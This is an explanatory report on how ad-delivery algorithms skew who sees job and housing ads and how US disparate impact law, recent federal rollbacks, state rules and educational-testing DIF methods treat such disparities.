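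If prices fully explained the delivery gap, the gap should be widest at the ages where showing ads to women costs the most extra compared with men. The next table compares the gap in Lambrecht and Tucker's counts with the price differences that their regression implies.

| Age | How many more times the ad appeared to men | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 15% | 2 cents |
| 25–34 | 34% | 13 cents |
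| 35–44 | 45% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 37% | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 22% | 8 cents |

The match is good between 25 and 44 but poor above that age, although the price estimates are imprecise.

Women who saw the ad clicked on it 0.167% of the time, compared with 0.131% for men. Lambrecht and Tucker conclude that the algorithm had not simply learned that women were uninterested. Infra-marginality weakens this evidence. If women are expensive to reach, the ad wins auctions only for women with a high predicted click rate. The women who see it could then click more often than men even if women in general were less interested.

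In smaller US tests, men also saw the ad more often on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, women received 14% of the views, but men were more likely to click, so predicted clicks may have contributed to the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see how any of the algorithms worked, and they call their evidence on bidding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

### Changing the budget and the picture

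A more direct test changes only the advertiser's budget. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran the same Facebook ad, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. This is strong evidence that market forces alone can change who sees an ad, and it is consistent with women costing more to reach.

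To isolate the effect of an ad's content, Ali and colleagues ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers. The people who saw a bodybuilding ad were more than 75% male, while those who saw a cosmetics ad were less than 10% male. Most of the difference came from the pictures. When the ads had only a web link and a blank picture, the audience was 48% male for the bodybuilding ad and 40% male for the cosmetics ad.

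The platform's reaction to early clicks does not seem to explain the gap, which was there from the start. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour without any significant change in click rates.

Ali and colleagues then made pictures 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the image. Among all US users, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was nearly 60% male, compared with about 45% for feminine ones. The hidden pictures gave much the same results as the visible ones. Viewers can't react to a picture they can't see, so Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically and using the results to choose the audience.

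Ali and colleagues next advertised 11 kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build an audience with White voters from some areas and Black voters from others. They then inferred viewers' race from the areas where the ads were shown.

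The study's housing ads had the same budget and target audience, but the audiences they reached ranged from 51% to 72% Black. That 21-point difference is the evidence of a skew. The 72% figure alone would not be, because an ad unrelated to housing also reached an audience that was about 72% Black.

These experiments show that prices and predictions can each skew delivery, but can't always measure how much of a gap each one causes. Suppose the job ad has a total value of 1.2 cents for a man and 1.05 cents for a woman, because the platform predicts slightly fewer clicks from women. The best rival ad is worth 1.0 cents for the man and 1.1 cents for the woman. The job ad reaches only the man, but it would reach both if either the predicted clicks or the rival ad's value were the same for the woman as for the man. Removing either difference would close the whole gap, so it makes no sense to attribute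 half of the gap to each.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

A platform could defend the results for lumber and supermarket jobs by saying that it was finding people with suitable experience. US employment law allows some preferences based on qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that this argument can't explain away. They paired ads for jobs that require similar qualifications at employers, or in industries, with very different shares of women:

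| Job | First ad | Second ad |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% women) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | A car dealership (18% in the industry) | A jeweller (62% in the industry) |

They ran the ads in each pair at the same time to the same audience, which had roughly equal numbers of men and women. If the platform considered only qualifications, both ads should have reached about the same share of women.

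On Facebook, each pair of ads ran with three different audiences, and in all nine trials the ad for the employer or industry with more women reached a significantly higher share of women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant difference, and the ninth showed a barely significant one. This doesn't prove that LinkedIn treated men and women equally, because in its smallest trials each ad appeared about 350 to 520 times, so a gap of less than about seven percentage points would not have been significant.

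Imana and colleagues had asked both platforms to find people likely to respond. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three trials for each job. An advertiser's choice of objective can therefore add to the disparity, but it didn't cause all of the disparity here. They hold the platform responsible for the remaining gaps.

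The pairs of ads rule out qualifications and competition as explanations, but not interest. Women may be more likely to click on a job ad from Instacart than on one from Domino's, in which case Facebook's predictions could be accurate. Someone who thinks accurate predictions are fair would see no problem, but others would object that a qualified woman may never hear about the Domino's job because few women work there now.

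### Meta's correction and the audits that followed

In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US government. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* reports that the company paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and developed a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the department announced that a court would oversee the settlement until 27 June 2026.

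VRS compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of all recent ad views among the people the advertiser targeted:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |target share − actual share|

If the target is 50% men and 50% women and the ad's views are 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers bids to bring the shares closer to the target. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required 91.7% to have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 81% to have a variance of no more than 10% by estimated race.

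The system corrects the final audience, so it can reduce a gap whether rivals' bids or the platform's predictions caused it. It doesn't explicitly use sex or race to set each bid, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using them directly.

Imana and colleagues tested VRS in 2025 by running 36 pairs of ads for products such as golf, hair care and insurance, and labelling one ad in each pair as housing to switch VRS on. Without VRS, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers didn't know Meta's target shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with VRS. That estimate makes those ads look closer to the target, but VRS clearly brought the audiences for very different products closer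 together.

The voluntary version seemed much weaker. An ad for a hair product reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black without VRS, about 44% Black when labelled as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% Black when labelled as a job or credit ad. This evidence comes from a single ad, but the pattern appeared with three different audiences.

Ads with VRS had smaller gaps, but on average they also reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups in the comparison saw the ad less, which is an example of the levelling-down problem.

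Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's targets. An ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance by sex, because the formula counts views instead of people. Large and small campaigns count equally too. Using data on political ads, the researchers calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the largest campaigns, which accounted for 79% of all views, though they don't show that Meta did this.

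They divided a $20 budget equally between Black men, Black women, White men and White women and ran a separate ad for each group, which generally reached more people in every group than VRS did. Employers may be unable to copy this method. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run their careers ad separately for men and women, Facebook rejected it under rules meant to prevent job discrimination. Meta could split the budget for advertisers, as it already does for other purposes.

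European equality bodies have since ruled on job ads. The campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show ads for real vacancies, using neutral words and pictures. Facebook showed the ads for mechanics mainly to men and the ads for teachers mainly to women. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira reports that in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in prohibited indirect gender discrimination.

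Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 report *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* adds that the institute did not find age discrimination. The report is based on an interview with a lawyer for one of the complainants. Meta had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over the company. In late 2025, France's equality watchdog also found unlawful discrimination and gave Meta three months to fix the problem.

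### Who caused the gap and who should correct it

Knowing the cause of a gap isn't enough to decide whether it is unfair. Ali and colleagues found that an ad for country music albums reached an audience that was 80% White, and one for hip-hop albums an audience that was 13% White. Facebook's predictions caused that difference, but few people would want a regulator to remove it. Conversely, a gap in job ads could come entirely from retailers' bids and still leave women with fewer chances to hear about good jobs. Under Traag and Waltman's causal definitions, someone still has to judge which effects are justified.

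Competition may not close such a gap either. Gary Becker expected competition to limit discrimination in hiring, because unprejudiced employers could hire undervalued workers cheaply. But Lambrecht and Tucker point out that women are the more expensive group to reach with ads, so an advertiser who wants the most views for its money has a reason to show the ad to men.

The choice of remedy depends on the cause. If Facebook stopped predicting who would click on job ads, that would remove the effect of the ads' pictures but not the effect of retailers' bids. Ali and colleagues suggest moving job and housing ads to a separate service where people search for themselves, which would avoid both problems but miss people who aren't looking.

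Correcting a price gap also costs money. Suppose it costs $8 to reach 1,000 men and $10 to reach 1,000 women, and an employer has $1,000 to spend:

| Rule | Men reached | Women reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the most people | 125,000 | 0 | 125,000 |
| Spend the same on each sex | 62,500 | 50,000 | 112,500 |
| Reach the same number of each sex | 55,556 | 55,556 | 111,111 |

Spending equally on men and women still reaches more men, and reaching equal numbers on the same budget reduces the total audience by 11%. Someone would have to pay another $125 to reach 62,500 men and 62,500 women. The employer could pay it, although it did not cause the higher price of reaching women. Meta could instead charge less for job ads shown to women and give up some of what retailers would have paid for the same space.

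## Who has to explain a gap: what the law accepts as proof

When a job ad reaches mostly men, the platform, the employer and rival advertisers can each blame someone else. Courts face the same problem when people complain about a disparity, and US law deals with it by dividing the burden of proof. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. A disparity isn't enough to win such a case, but it can oblige a company to justify the practice.

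### The three steps of a case

The Supreme Court read the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A case now has up to three steps:

| Step | Who has to prove it | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The worker | A particular employment practice causes a disparate impact |
| Justification | The employer | The practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity |
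| Alternative | The worker | The employer refuses to adopt another practice that would meet its needs with less disparity |

Suppose a company's screening model passes 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants. A rejected applicant shows that the model produced the gap, and the company shows that people with higher scores do better work. The applicant still wins if their expert builds a model that predicts performance equally well but passes 58% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and the company refuses to switch to it.

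Lawyers disagree about how good the alternative has to be. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) describes it as a practice that would "meet the employer's needs". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies, requires it to be "equally effective", taking cost into account, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office added those two words in square brackets when quoting the statute. Under its reading, an employer could reject a model with a smaller disparity because it costs slightly more to run.

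### What a statistic proves

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case about the diploma rule, the lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled for the Black workers anyway. It cited census figures showing that 34% of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and another case in which 58% of White candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. None of these figures described the company's own applicants, but they were enough for the Court to require the company to justify its rules. Duke Power lost because it couldn't show that the rules were related to the work. Employees who had never met the requirements were doing their jobs well.

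The Court was stricter about statistics in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Most of an Alaskan salmon cannery's production-line workers were nonwhite, while most people in its other jobs were white. The Court held that this contrast did not establish a case, because the relevant comparison is with people qualified for those other jobs. Suppose 70% of the line workers and 10% of the skilled workers are nonwhite. If 10% of the qualified candidates for skilled jobs are also nonwhite, hiring for those jobs has not produced a gap. The Court also required the workers who sued to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

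*Wards Cove* left the worker with the burden of proving that a practice was unjustified. In 1991 Congress moved that burden to the employer but still required the worker to identify the practice. It made an exception when the parts of a decision-making process can't be separated, in which case workers may challenge the whole process. This exception could matter for a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of variables.

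*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) extended the doctrine to the Fair Housing Act. Texas had approved tax credits for 49.7% of proposed homes for non-elderly tenants in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were White, but for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were White. A fair housing group argued that this kept Black families out of White suburbs. The Court allowed claims of this kind but required "robust causality", so that defendants don't have to answer for disparities they did not create. The trial judge dismissed the case the following year because the group hadn't shown that a particular practice caused the pattern.

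Defendants can use this requirement to blame a market effect. The strength of that argument depends on whether they must have caused the underlying gap or only the disparity that results from their practice. Duke Power did not create the racial gap in schooling, but its diploma rule turned that gap into a gap in promotions, and the Court made the company justify the rule. By the same reasoning, a lender whose model relies on income would have to justify using it, even though employers caused the differences in pay. The Office of Legal Counsel wants workers to show that the practice itself, and not "external factors", caused the disparity. If a court counted unequal schooling as an external factor, it is hard to see how the workers in *Griggs* could have won.

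A disparity alone also doesn't justify throwing out a result. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of White candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who did well. To discard the results lawfully, the city would have needed strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case. Besides the pass rates, that meant evidence that the exam wasn't relevant to the job or that a better alternative existed.

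Judges disagree on whether the size of a gap matters. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, cite a 2017 count of federal appeals courts in employment cases. Six accepted that a gap should be practically as well as statistically significant, three rejected this, and three had no clear position. A tiny but statistically significant gap could therefore be enough to start a case in Boston but not in New York.

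### Adverse impact and unfairness in the 1978 Guidelines

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to tell employers how to check their hiring tests. *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, quotes the Guidelines' definition of adverse impact as a "substantially different rate of selection" that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rough test of what counts as "substantially" different, the agencies divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate and generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The screening model in the earlier example has a ratio of 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70.

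The rule has exceptions because the ratio can be misleading. Suppose an employer hires 40% of its male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. It then runs a recruitment drive aimed at women, which brings in 300 female applicants, many with little experience. It hires 80 of them. The number of women hired has doubled, but their selection rate has dropped to 27% and the ratio from 1.0 to 0.67. Under the Guidelines, a large gap may therefore not count when special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

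The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures also direct agencies to look first at the whole hiring process. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Black candidates who had failed a written test for promotion could challenge the test, even though the state went on to promote a larger share of Black candidates than White ones. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed the test, and the state promoted 23% and 14% of them, respectively. An employer that uses one algorithm to screen applications and another to rank the remaining applicants therefore can't defend the screening algorithm by pointing only to its final selection rates.

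The Guidelines define unfairness separately from adverse impact. A test may be unfair when one group typically scores lower than another and the difference in scores doesn't correspond to a difference in job performance. Suppose women score lower than men on a warehouse's strength test and pass at 0.6 times the rate. The test has an adverse impact. It is also unfair in this sense if women load as many boxes as men, but not if they load correspondingly fewer.

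This definition is close to the view that fairness is about a model's errors. Adverse impact prompts an investigation, in which the employer looks for unfairness if it has enough data. If the employer finds unfairness, it can replace the test or change how it uses the scores, so that people's chances of selection match their chances of doing the job well. As with other tests of errors, a biased benchmark, such as ratings from a supervisor who undervalues women's work, can hide unfairness.

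### Testing for a less discriminatory alternative

For a human manager's judgement, the search for an alternative is mostly guesswork. With an algorithm, an analyst can build the alternative and measure it. Auerbach and colleagues designed a statistical test for this final step of a case. It asks whether some other permissible algorithm would be more accurate for each group and also less unfair, where unfairness means the gap between the groups on a chosen measure. For groups r and b, a candidate must satisfy

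accuracy for r > (1 + Δr) × current accuracy for r
accuracy for b > (1 + Δb) × current accuracy for b
unfairness < (1 − Δf) × current unfairness

The analyst chooses the three Δ values, which set how large the improvement must be. For example, suppose an algorithm makes the right decision for 90% of group r and 80% of group b. If the analyst uses the 10-point gap as the measure of unfairness and sets Δr and Δb at zero and Δf at 0.3, a candidate that is right for 91% and 85% qualifies, because it is more accurate for both groups and reduces the gap to 6 points. A candidate that is right for 89.5% and 86% doesn't qualify, because it is slightly less accurate for group r. Yet its gap is only 3.5 points, and if the groups are the same size, it is more accurate overall than the original algorithm. A court might well accept it as an alternative, so with these settings the test may be stricter than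 the law.

The test has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a promising candidate, by any method.
3. Check on the test set whether the improvements are statistically significant. The analyst does this by repeatedly resampling the data to see how much the results vary.
4. Repeat the process with several random splits and take the median p-value. At the 5% level, the analyst concludes that the algorithm is improvable only if the median is below 2.5%.

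Auerbach and colleagues prove that combining p-values from repeated splits makes the test harder to manipulate than relying on a single split. With a single split, an analyst could try 20 and report only the best. If the splits were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. Splits of the same data aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the analyst would still have a reason to pick the best one.

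Auerbach and colleagues tested an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in a programme of intensive care management. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their health. Black patients typically had lower costs than equally sick White patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Auerbach and colleagues found that a different algorithm could be much fairer without being less accurate, but they could not establish that accuracy could improve much without a loss of fairness.

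This is good evidence that a company's claim of necessity can be false, but the hospital is a favourable case because its algorithm predicted the wrong thing. A lender whose model already predicts repayment well may have less room for improvement. Failing to find a better model doesn't prove that none exists, since the test's starting assumption is that the current algorithm can't be improved. The test also doesn't correct a biased benchmark.

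The alternative must also be lawful. The 1991 amendments forbid employers to adjust test scores or set different cutoffs by race or sex. So an employer can't fix a disparity by giving each group its own threshold, as some researchers have modelled for courts and clinics. The employer needs a single model with a smaller disparity.

### Rules that require a measurement and rules that require a verdict

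Lawsuits come after the harm, but some governments require companies to test their models in advance. Only some of these rules define what counts as a failure.

| Rule | What the company has to do | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's law on hiring tools | Publish impact ratios from an independent audit | No |
| Federal rule on AVMs | Adopt controls to ensure compliance with discrimination laws | No, but those laws apply |
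| Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurers | Estimate racial gaps in approvals and premiums | Yes, as a trigger for more tests |

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for disparities by calculating impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and must publish a summary. An employer whose ratio is 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure, and readers have to judge for themselves whether the gap is fair.

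The audit can also use a different cutoff from the one the employer uses. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women do, for a ratio of 0.82. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread and the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the ratio at that cutoff is about 0.60. Someone reading the published audit would think the tool meets the four-fifths rule, even though the ratio for interviews is well below 0.80.

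By contrast, six federal agencies prescribed no test, measure or tolerance for discrimination in their final rule on AVMs, which applies to mortgage lenders and companies that package mortgages into securities. Congress had named four aims, including confidence in the estimates and protection against manipulated data, and the agencies added compliance with anti-discrimination laws as a fifth. They pointed out that lenders already had to obey those laws. When commenters suggested an independent body to test the models, the agencies replied that lenders were free to use one.

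The flexibility lets lenders adopt better tests as they appear. It also means the requirement is only as strict as the laws it refers to. If regulators decide that a credit law no longer covers unequal effects, lenders have less to check, even if the text of the AVM rule stays the same.

Colorado has come closest to defining when a gap is unfair. Under its 2021 law on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms, a practice is unfair discrimination if it correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately negative outcome that goes beyond a reasonable relationship to insurance costs. The law can therefore allow gaps that are actuarially fair. In a 2023 draft rule, the state's insurance division proposed that life insurers infer applicants' race from names and addresses and estimate gaps in approval rates and premiums. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage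 points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would lead to further tests of the outside data behind it.

New York State's insurance regulator asks insurers, in a 2024 circular letter, to measure disparities, look for a legitimate explanation if they find a disproportionate effect, and then search for a less discriminatory alternative. These are the three steps of a disparate impact case in court, but the insurer carries out all of them itself. The regulator lists several suitable measures of disparity, including the adverse impact ratio, but sets no threshold.

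Publishing a ratio takes little work and the result is hard to dispute, but it may change nothing. A tolerance gives a company a target and a regulator a rule to enforce, but someone has to justify the number, as with the limits that Huang and Hooker applied to car insurers. Colorado's draft sensibly uses its five-point tolerance to decide when an insurer must explain a gap, rather than to separate fair from unfair.

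### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. It directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. By December 2026 the effects varied by field.

The biggest formal change is in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, removed the "effects test" that had been in the bureau's credit regulation since 1977. According to a summary by the law firm Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule states that the credit law does not provide for disparate impact liability. The bureau had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision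 and enforcement. Courts can still interpret the statute differently, but a borrower who brings a disparate impact claim must now argue against the regulation.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed on 14 January to delete its disparate impact rules, and still described this as a proposed rule in a later document. Deleting the rules would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, which interprets the Fair Housing Act itself. That law also covers home loans, so it gives someone refused a mortgage a way to bring a disparate impact claim that someone refused a credit card doesn't have.

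The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025. The health department did the same on 24 July 2026, with immediate effect, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports. Auerbach and colleagues had named the health department as the likely enforcer in a case like their hospital's. A 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private individuals from bringing disparate impact claims under these rules, so the health department's change leaves patients with little recourse under them.

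Employment law is more confused. In an opinion dated 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been applying Title VII unconstitutionally. The office argues that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to avoid disparities. To prevent this, it would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and the office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and high school diplomas are related to the job.

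The worry about quotas is reasonable, and the Supreme Court shares it. New Haven's decision to discard its exam is an example of what the office fears. But the proposed presumption is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court struck down a diploma requirement and an aptitude test. The office replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The Court, however, expressly based its decision on consequences and accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent.

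Under the opinion, an employer that refuses an equally effective model with a smaller racial gap gives a court reason to infer discrimination. But the office also says that a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer with two equally effective models could therefore face a claim whichever it picks. Pauline Kim, a legal scholar quoted by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argued in 2022 that removing the features that bias an algorithm is usually a way to avoid discrimination, not reverse discrimination. In *Ricci*, the Court likewise distinguished between discarding results and designing a fair test beforehand.

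The opinion doesn't change the statute. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026), written for human resources managers, explains that workers can still sue. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says that the opinion binds only the EEOC. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has still removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when the National Law Review described the plan. The plan would leave other agencies free to keep using the Guidelines.

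One of the opinion's arguments applies even to purely descriptive tests. An employer often can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact without measuring it, so the office complains that the Guidelines inject race into almost every employment decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing. A company that stops testing won't find problems that workers or state officials could still sue over. If it continues, it creates a record that someone could use against it, whether it ignores a gap or responds to one.

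States are moving in the other direction. Illinois law makes it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student loan company over its use of AI and other practices.

### Whether algorithms make disparities easier to prove

Yunsieg Kim (not the Pauline Kim mentioned above) and Eisler argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) that algorithms make discrimination easier to challenge, though many legal scholars think they make it harder. A human manager may judge two identical CVs differently before and after lunch, so it is hard to tell whether a pattern reflects one practice or many separate decisions. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and anyone with access can run it again with different inputs.

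This helps most with the need to identify a practice. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women at Walmart, partly because thousands of managers had made decisions in their own ways. In 2025, by contrast, a federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* described an AI system that recommends job applicants as a "unified policy" and let a nationwide case proceed. That group claim concerns age discrimination, which the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly does not address.

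Kim and Eisler also think algorithms make alternatives easier to propose. A worker can't change how a manager thinks, but an expert can remove a variable from a model, retrain it and measure the difference. The improvability test supports them. They add that a company will struggle to justify a model that its engineers can't explain.

That last claim is less convincing. Pauline Kim called the doctrine "a poor fit" for algorithmic hiring in 2017, and Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained part of the problem in 2016. A developer trains a hiring model to predict some measure of good work, so the employer can usually show that the model's scores correlate with that measure without explaining how the model works. If a court accepts the correlation as a justification, the employer passes this step almost automatically, even if the measure of good work is biased. The Office of Legal Counsel's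 lower standard would make this step even easier to pass.

Kim and Eisler accept that few such cases have succeeded, and they blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm rejected them, and they see only their own result. The plaintiff in *Mobley* applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and one rejection came in less than an hour, which suggested that an algorithm had made the decision. Most applicants don't get a clue like that, and he still could not see how other people had fared.

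Kim and Eisler propose three remedies. Civil rights groups could send fictitious applications through hiring systems, as they have long done with landlords. Companies would have to report outcomes by group, and regulators would gain the right to see total results without demanding source code.

The essay doesn't mention that invented applications identical except for the name would not have caught Duke Power's diploma rule, because either both candidates would have had a diploma or neither would. To find that kind of disparity, a tester needs a realistic pool of applicants or the employer's real results, so the reporting requirement matters more.

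Kim and Eisler want to model that requirement on the EEO-1 report, in which employers tell the government the race and sex of their workers. But the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the report, and Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*, reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December to end the data collection. The report was already incomplete, because it covers the people a company employs and not those it turned away. After *Wards Cove*, a worker needs figures on qualified applicants and on the practice that excluded them, and usually only the employer has those.

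## Why analysts say disparity or fairness

Under the US hiring guidelines, a gap in selection rates counts as adverse impact, and a gap in test scores may be unfair if there is no matching gap in job performance. Researchers in educational testing made a similar distinction in the 1980s and explained why. Organisations that test models today use "disparity", "bias" and "fairness" in conflicting ways, and only some of them explain their choice.

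### How educational testing separated a statistic from a verdict

Test developers used to look for "item bias" in test questions, which they call items. The term described a statistical pattern but also implied that the question was unfair. In *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, Zumbo (2007) recounts that researchers switched to a "more palatable" term, differential item functioning (DIF), because the subject was highly politicised. Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer had suggested the new term as a fairly neutral name.

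Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people in different groups who have about the same knowledge perform differently on a question. Once the statistic had its own name, researchers could separate two explanations for the difference. In item impact, the groups really differ in what the question is supposed to measure. In item bias, an irrelevant feature of the question causes the difference.

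*A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US test developer, flags questions. ETS first matches people from different groups by their test scores. Suppose 4,000 people from a reference group and 4,000 from a protected group answer two questions and, for simplicity, ETS sorts them into low and high scorers. Three-quarters of the reference group are high scorers, compared with a quarter of the protected group.

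| Share who answer correctly (reference group / protected group) | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 40% / 40% | 25% / 40% |
| High scorers | 75% / 75% | 60% / 75% |
| Everyone | 66.3% / 48.8% | 51.3% / 48.8% |

Question 1 has an overall gap of 17.5 percentage points but no DIF, because people with similar scores do equally well on it. Question 2 has an overall gap of only 2.5 points but a lot of DIF, since it is harder for the reference group at both levels. ETS measures this with the Mantel-Haenszel statistic, which it puts on a scale of question difficulty:

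DIF value = −2.35 × ln(α)

Here α is the reference group's odds of a right answer divided by the protected group's odds, among people with similar scores. The odds are the share who get the question right divided by the share who get it wrong. For Question 2, α is 0.5 and the DIF value is +1.63. A negative value would mean the question was harder for the protected group.

ETS puts each question in one of three categories, ignoring the sign of its value. Category A is for values below 1.0 or not significantly different from zero. Category C is for values of at least 1.5 that are significantly above 1.0, and Category B is for everything else. Question 2 belongs in C. With 400 people per group instead of 4,000, its value would still be 1.63, but it would not be significantly above 1.0, so the question would move to B.

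A Category C flag starts a review. When ETS has DIF results before it assembles a test, its staff may use a Category C question only if the test needs it. They must document the need, have another reviewer confirm it, and justify the view that performance on the question isn't unfairly related to group membership. If the results arrive after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on the test examine every Category C question, and people from outside ETS take part in review sessions. Before it reports scores, ETS must drop any question that reviewers consider possibly unfair.

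The reviewers need to know what the test is for. In Zieky's example, women find a question about breast cancer easier than men with similar scores do. The question is fair in a licensing exam for nurses if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. A flag can also come from poor matching. If a mathematics test is mostly algebra, people with the same total score may differ in geometry, and a good geometry question can show DIF.

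Often nobody can find the cause of differential item functioning (DIF). Zumbo quotes a 1993 account of ETS test developers who could not explain why some "perfectly reasonable items" had large DIF values. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) notes that a DIF flag shows an association between group membership and performance, not a cause. If men do better on a question about basketball, for example, it may be because they have more experience with the sport.

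*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) offers some evidence on how often DIF flags indicate bias. The study used language models to predict DIF from the wording of questions, and most of the words linked to DIF seemed to reflect content the test was meant to cover. However, the questions had already passed strict checks for bias, so flags may be more likely to indicate bias in tests without such checks.

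Matching people by test score is also partly circular, because the score comes from the questions being checked for bias. ETS reduces this problem by removing questions with high DIF from the total and matching people again. But the textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* points out that if every question is biased against a group, comparisons based on the test's own scores can't separate the bias from a real difference in knowledge. Tests that compare a valuation model's predictions with sale prices have the same problem.

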